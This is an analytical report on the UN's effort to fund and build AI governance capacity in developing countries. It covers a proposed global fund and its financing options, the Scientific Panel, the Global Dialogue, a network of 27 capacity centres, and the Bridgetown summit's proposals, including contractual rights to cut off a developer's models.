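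The UN counts 92 states as vulnerable, meaning least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing countries. If the fund divided $1 billion to $3 billion equally among them, each would get about $11 million to $33 million, or roughly $3 million to $8 million a year over four years. These figures are only illustrative, since the Secretary-General promised to help a cohort, not all 92. A cohort of 20 would get $50 million to $150 million each. It is hard to judge whether that would buy the whole package, because the United Nations report does not estimate the cost of one country's minimum capacity.

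The Secretary-General also proposed a coordination platform where funders would share their plans every quarter, agree on common measures of success and find projects to support together. The platform would not finance anything itself. The need for it is fairly clear. In early 2025 a summit on AI in Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund, and the European Union launched €200 billion of investment in AI, but several announcements around that time identified no clear source of money. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, recent announcements might still miss 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, more than half of the 92. If the African money doesn't arrive, the number could be much higher.

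A matching service would pair in-kind donations, such as cloud credits or training courses, with countries that asked for them. Companies might also sell their services at a discount or without profit, and in return gain access to new markets and potential recruits. This complicates governance, because a ministry that depends on a supplier's cheap computing will find it hard to reject that supplier's products. The Global Solutions Initiative warned in its comments on the options that any new fund, platform or in-kind scheme needs protection against conflicts of interest.

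### Where the money would come from

Governments and philanthropies would provide the core of the fund. The most novel addition is a donation by large technology platforms of 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions", which the report does not define. On a $100 purchase, this would be one to five cents. Raising $1 billion would require $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $2 trillion at the higher one, and raising $3 billion would require $30 trillion or $6 trillion. The donations could be spread over several years, but the transactions would probably still have to include online shopping and payments, not just AI subscriptions, to reach these totals.

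The proposal was inspired by a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. That averages about $130 million a year, so at the same pace the AI fund would take between seven and eight years to reach $1 billion and about 23 years to reach $3 billion. Governments could choose whether to join the airline scheme, but in France, a leading contributor, the charge was a mandatory tax on passengers. The Secretary-General acknowledged that his version would rely on donations instead of taxation, but he didn't say why companies would keep paying. Each would have a reason to leave it to its competitors, and the $83,155 that the Joint SDG Fund had received from the private sector since 2017 is not a promising precedent. He also suggested small voluntary contributions from cryptocurrency exchanges, which raise the same problem.

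Another option is to borrow against future aid, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank turns the pledges into bonds, and investors' money goes to vaccination programmes immediately. The donors' later payments repay the investors. According to the United Nations report, this nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

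Such bonds make donors' future contributions available sooner but do not add to them. Suppose donors pledged $50 million a year for 20 years, or $1 billion altogether. At 4% interest, investors would lend about $680 million against those pledges. This can be worth it for vaccines, since a child vaccinated today may be protected for decades. The Secretary-General thought the model particularly suitable for data centres, but donors would be paying for chips long after they had become obsolete. Bonds would make more sense for clinical records and language data, which last longer. In either case, donors would have to make legally binding pledges, and in the Compact they had agreed only to voluntary options.

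Creditors could also cancel a poor country's debt if it spent an equivalent amount on AI infrastructure, skills and institutions. The Secretary-General presented this as immediate fiscal relief. But if a government owes $20 million this year and must instead spend $20 million on AI, it has no more money for anything else. It gains only if it values the AI spending, or can spread it over a longer period than the debt payments. It could lose out if it would not otherwise have repaid the debt in full.

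The model for paying out the money is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. National bodies design the programmes, independent experts review them, and further payments depend on meeting targets. This works best when the target is close to the real aim. The number of people receiving HIV treatment, for instance, is a good measure of an HIV programme. The milestones suggested for AI debt swaps are computing equipment, numbers of trained professionals and national strategies, but a government could meet all of them without ever testing a product. A target such as the share of public AI systems tested before purchase would reward governance more directly. Payment by results also works badly for the poorest countries if they need the money before they can produce results, so the Secretary-General kept ordinary grants for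 countries at level 0.

### Whether training produces better governance

The strongest evidence for training in the United Nations report is the Secretary-General's claim that over 87% of graduates of a programme run by the German Agency for International Cooperation "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". He says this demonstrates that such help is effective. The programme is close to what the health ministry needs. Officials work through five modules, with scenarios and country case studies, and draft procurement guidelines, methods for assessing an algorithm's impact and rules for regulatory sandboxes.

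The claim has no source and is hard to interpret. Officials do not implement a national strategy alone, so ten graduates working for the same government could all be counted for one strategy. "Implemented" might mean that they helped write the strategy, or only that it existed. Governments already preparing strategies may also have been the most eager to send people on the course, in which case many of the strategies would have appeared without it. It is impossible to say how much the training achieved without knowing how many officials took part, which countries they came from, and what happened in similar countries that sent nobody.

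None of the report's other examples of non-financial help shows that a government became better at governing. The UK Biobank gives 30,000 researchers access to health data, a network in Nepal trained health workers in AI-assisted diagnosis, and ITU's AI skills coalition has 50 partners. These are signs of activity, and the first two concern the use of data and AI rather than its governance. The Secretary-General himself listed the lack of a shared understanding of which measures close capacity gaps as one of the risks facing funders. Finding out more would be fairly cheap. If a course had more applicants than places, its organisers could choose among them by lot. Two years later, evaluators could check whether the trained officials' ministries had tested more products or obtained better contracts than the ministries of applicants who were not chosen.

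### A shortage of money and the cost of waiting

The plan arrived at a bad time. United Nations University's *The UN is reinventing its finances* reports that official development aid fell more sharply in 2025 than ever before, and gives little reason to expect the money back soon. The UN was also cutting staff and merging offices. It repeatedly ran short of cash because some members paid their contributions late and it had to return whatever it had not spent. The General Assembly agreed to end those refunds only in June 2026. The digital office that drew up the financing options had only a handful of secure posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding, according to Global Solutions Initiative.

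United Nations University is more hopeful about new kinds of finance. UNICEF runs a cryptocurrency fund, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency with an AA+ credit rating, has sold bonds on international markets. But that agency lends money and gets much of it back. A fund that gave grants to the poorest countries would have no such income, so it could borrow only if donors backed its debt.

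The Secretary-General argued that cutting back on AI now would be short-sighted, because the technology will shape economies and societies for decades, and regions that gain access to it will become new markets. He did not estimate what a delay would cost. Waiting to buy computing equipment may even save money, since the Advisory Body noted that any given AI system gets cheaper over time. Delay is more harmful for governance, because people are already using AI systems that their governments have never examined, and a contract that a ministry signs without testing the product or securing a right to leave may bind it for years. If donors will pay for only part of the plan, the argument against delay is a reason to fund testers and negotiators first and servers later.

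## What had been built and funded by December 2026

### The Panel and its mandate

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set the terms for the Panel and the Global Dialogue promised in the Compact. The Panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and the Dialogue is a meeting where governments, companies and others discuss them. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a South Centre paper, notes that the Panel must also help improve capacity-building. Neither body can make rules or pay for a testing laboratory.

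Negotiators disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the Panel. Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to give it some administrative guidance and play a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the Panel from large technology companies, although four of its 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States.

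The Panel reports every year, whereas the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to produce each assessment. A health ministry choosing software can't wait that long, but faster work leaves less time for checking. The Panel's short thematic briefs, such as the November 2026 brief on capacity-building, get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 member states did not vote.

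### The American objection

The United States and Paraguay cast the two votes against. The American delegation called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. A few months earlier, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. That position went further than the confidential American paper of 2024, which had only called new bodies premature. At home, the administration has relied more on the companies. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), several technology executives signed an agreement with Trump in September 2026 that focused mainly on self-regulation.

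The UN's defenders reply that the Panel's job is to clarify risks and trade-offs, not to prescribe policy. Participants at a February meeting of diplomats and experts made this argument, according to the United Nations Foundation's summary, *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). They also called the UN the only forum where every country has an equal seat. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres similarly says that the Dialogue gives each country a voice and the Panel gives all of them the same evidence.

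This is a good answer to the charge against the Panel, which has no power over anyone. It is less convincing on the worry about where the process might lead, because Guterres also wants independent oversight of AI and accountability for the companies that build it. An equal seat also doesn't give the UN access to those companies' models. Poor countries can use the Panel's findings without Washington's approval, but independent tests of American frontier models would need the developers' cooperation or an American law.

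### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres named capacity as one of four priorities, along with safety, human rights and transparency, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The agenda included "bridging AI divides". Diplomats had not expected quick results. According to the United Nations Foundation's summary, the Dialogue is meant first to build trust and a shared understanding. The next session is planned for New York in May 2027.

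In November Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This can't be literally true. More than 140 of the UN's 193 members sponsored the Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity in 2024, and only 82 members are outside the 111, so at least 58 of the 111 had already sponsored an AI resolution. Guterres may have meant something closer to the Advisory Body's count of 118 countries outside the main AI initiatives.

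The Dialogue included governments that smaller groups leave out. But a delegate can attend a two-day meeting without the evidence or staff needed to influence it. Danish wants the Panel to press for money and training so that developing countries can take part properly in such talks.

### A network of 27 centres

The network exists, though the General Assembly did not build it. At an event during the Assembly, Saudi Arabia and Kenya invited other countries to join them, and Zawya reports that the organisers linked their appeal to the Secretary-General's financing report. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said countries needed to work together to "strengthen institutional readiness", according to Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event*.

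By the AI summit in India in February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions for the network. Six were in Africa (Kenya, Ethiopia, Rwanda, Senegal, Guinea and South Africa) and five in Asia (Saudi Arabia, India, China, Vietnam and Kazakhstan). The others were Brazil, Trinidad and Tobago, and Slovakia. The members formally established the network in Geneva on 5 July, the day before the Dialogue opened, according to the Shanghai government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). In November Guterres said it had 27 centres in five regions, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). The number of countries may be smaller, since Brazil alone nominated two universities. Some members are in rich countries, such as HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society.

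Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026), a record of the network's session in India, reports that the members have adopted a cooperation framework and that each centre fills in an "offer sheet" listing the services it can provide to others. The members were also preparing blueprints for countries without their own centre.

The most impressive figures at that session came from a Saudi programme that trains women in AI. About 29,000 women had registered and 6,000 had finished, from 86 countries. The reported completion rate was 89%, but 6,000 is 21% of 29,000, so the rate presumably covers only women who began the course, which would be about 6,700. The course takes 26 hours and leads to an entry-level Microsoft certificate. Kenya used a version of it to train more than 300 women in its foreign ministry, which could help the country negotiate about AI. But such a basic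 course doesn't teach an official to test a diagnostic assistant, and the programme belongs to one Saudi centre, so the number of graduates doesn't measure what the network has added.

The network has met the 2024 design best on geography. The Advisory Body wanted at least one or two centres in each region, and 27 centres in five regions is more than enough. Sharing computing power has been harder because the member institutions are short of processors themselves. In February an Ethiopian member still described wider access to computing power as something the network might achieve in future. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, says that researchers and developers in all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 graphics processing units (GPUs) (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*).

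A related weakness of the offer sheets is that they start with what a centre has, which is likely to be courses, while a ministry may need a lawyer or a tester who speaks a particular language. Donors would learn much more about the shortage of governance capacity from a matching list of requests, with a note of which ones nobody could meet.

### The fund is still a proposal

At a press conference on 23 November 2026, Guterres said that the General Assembly had proposed the fund. Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), a set of fact-checks, rated this unsupported because Guterres had proposed it to the Assembly. Later in the press conference, he called it "the global fund proposed" and gave its target as $3 billion, the top of the range in his 2025 plan. Mills had reported in September that the Assembly had acted on the Panel and the Dialogue but not on the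 fund.

No pledge to the fund is known. UN officials had said they expected pledges at the Bridgetown summit on AI safety that day, but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions none. A donor may have made a pledge elsewhere, but the fund has not been set up, so it cannot spend the money. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade the Assembly and the donors.

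He has also narrowed his description of the fund's purpose. He told reporters that it would help developing countries benefit fully from AI, which is about using the technology. The 2025 plan also included writing laws and taking part in negotiations.

### Other offers of help

Developing countries can also look for help to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. Mills reports that 29 countries signed up, most of them low- or middle-income, and that the organization emphasizes technology transfer and development over safety and rights. Its value to a member will depend on how much China pays and what China asks in return.

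Mills also calls it a rival bloc that is attracting poorer countries faster than the UN can reach them. This seems exaggerated, since 117 states voted for the Panel. The 29 signatures also can't be compared directly with the network's 27 centres, because a country can sign up to an organization without supplying any training or expertise.

China also belongs to the UN's network, so a government does not have to choose between the two. At the network's launch, a Chinese diplomat said China supported AI governance "within the UN framework", according to the Hunan government's *China Attends Launch of Global AI Capacity Development Network* (2026).

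The largest sum is in Africa, where the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026. UNDP (2026) describes the aim as "orchestrating" $1 billion a year for ten years. The partners plan to raise the money from governments, development banks and private investors, and have not promised to provide it all themselves. They will study where AI could increase a country's productivity, prepare projects for financing, and bring investors together. They will start with five countries and want to reach twenty by the end of 2027. Split equally among twenty countries, $1 billion a year would come to $50 million each.

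One intended result is software to support clinical decisions in local health centres, much like the ministry's diagnostic assistant. But none of the three stages involves testing such software or training anyone to regulate it. If the initiative succeeds, African health ministries will have more products to evaluate, possibly without any more people to do it.

A much smaller UNDP project deals directly with control. Sputnik's *UN to Launch Program to Reduce Countries' Reliance on US AI Technologies* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an Axios story, describes a pilot with the Swiss-based DFINITY Foundation. Five governments will test AI applications while choosing where to keep their data. One possible use is analysing the medical records of 200,000 patients. UNDP will study costs, ease of use and officials' responses to learn which tasks suit AI, which makes the pilot useful for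 governance despite its small size.

### Whether help creates dependence

The pilot stems from concern that governments using American or Chinese cloud services could expose their data to those countries' surveillance and retention rules. Danish raises a similar economic concern, arguing that large AI companies already extract data from developing countries and keep most of the value. Free training and cheap computing can worsen the problem if officials learn only one company's tools and ministries store their records in formats that are costly to move.

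Suppliers are involved in the UN's own work. In September 2026 the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies launched a blueprint that guides governments through writing a national AI strategy, with Lesotho as the first user. The programme in the office's *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (2026) listed a Microsoft data-centre director as moderator of the launch and an executive of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, as a panellist. Lesotho's first question was how to get compute with limited energy and water, and companies that sell compute have an interest in the answer. The listing is not evidence that either company shaped Lesotho's strategy.

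The companies argue that countries also lose out by going without AI. Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it needed to spread faster in the global South. Recipients also want the technology, but on better terms. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI in its own way.

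Both points are reasonable, but neither removes the conflict of interest. Moving to a Swiss supplier would not either, because a government can keep its data at home and still be unable to run its software without the company that wrote it. As a practical safeguard, donors could pay for the testers and the cost of switching, and suppliers could be excluded from choosing the tests.

### The Bridgetown summit

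Barbados and the UN held the summit in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that more than 250 delegates took part and that Mottley said a state unable to understand and regulate AI cannot protect its people. This is the simplest argument for governance capacity, and it doesn't depend on whether one state's weakness harms others.

The summit's organisers had not planned to negotiate an agreement. The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Xinhua's account gives no amounts or deadlines for that investment.

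Participants also proposed shared regional pools of GPUs to give each country a basic level of computing power. Pooling works because countries rarely need their full capacity at the same time. Suppose ten countries each need 100 GPUs a tenth of the time, independently of one another. If each bought its own, they would need 1,000 in total. A shared pool of 300 would be enough whenever no more than three countries needed their share at once, which is about 98.7% of the time. The saving would shrink if they all needed the machines together, for example during an epidemic. The countries would also have to agree on who goes first, who pays for electricity and whose law protects the data. Regulators could use the pool to test open-weight models, but only if its rules reserved time for them.

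The call for stronger institutions to handle AI risks addresses the governance gap more directly. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that Gill, citing the World Bank, said high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so at least 19 of them must have no team. A team needs skilled people, the authority to demand information and contacts abroad, all of which cost less than a data centre.

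Guterres's main proposal was a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, safety standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could apply it. He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. Gill said countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and stressed that it was "not a treaty" and "not regulation".

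With a common method, a small ministry would not have to invent its own tests, and it could learn from shared incident reports that a model update had started missing sepsis in another country. It would still need its own test cases in its own languages. Support for applying the framework is therefore essential for poor countries, but that is the part of the proposal that needs money, and the fund for it is missing.

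Guterres asked member states to develop the framework within a year. About 22 months passed between the Compact's promise of a Panel and the Panel's first report, and the Panel only reviews research. Agreeing on independent oversight of powerful companies looks much harder.

### Cutting off a model as a condition of sale

Asked whether Barbados should have a "kill switch" to end access to a frontier developer's models in an emergency, Mottley said yes, and that the right to say "that's it. No more" had to be a condition of the sale. A government could try to set this condition without waiting for the UN. Mottley also agreed that a developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank.

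This is a sensible demand for a system that the government buys. The health ministry can always tell nurses to stop using the diagnostic assistant, but a good clause would also end the ministry's payments, return its records and require the company to shut down any connection to the clinics' computers. The ministry would still have to decide when to invoke the clause and how to replace the software.

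The clause would do much less outside government purchases, because a contract binds only its parties. It would not cover a chatbot that citizens use on their phones or an assistant that a private hospital buys. To stop those, Barbados would need a law, an authority to enforce it and the cooperation of companies or internet providers. If an open-weight model runs on a local computer, there may be no seller who can switch it off. The clause also would not help the hacked bank if the attacker had bought the AI agent in another country. Compensation would then depend on liability law and on a court able to make a foreign company pay.

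Barbados also has little bargaining power. It has fewer than 300,000 people, so a large developer could decline its terms and lose very little. French President Emmanuel Macron similarly proposed using market access by requiring companies to accept the principles of his Paris Call on AI security, but the European market is far larger. Caribbean governments could improve their position by buying together. Their regional organization, CARICOM, has agreed to set up a commission to advise on AI policy. Drafting a standard contract with a tested right to disconnect would be a useful first job for it.
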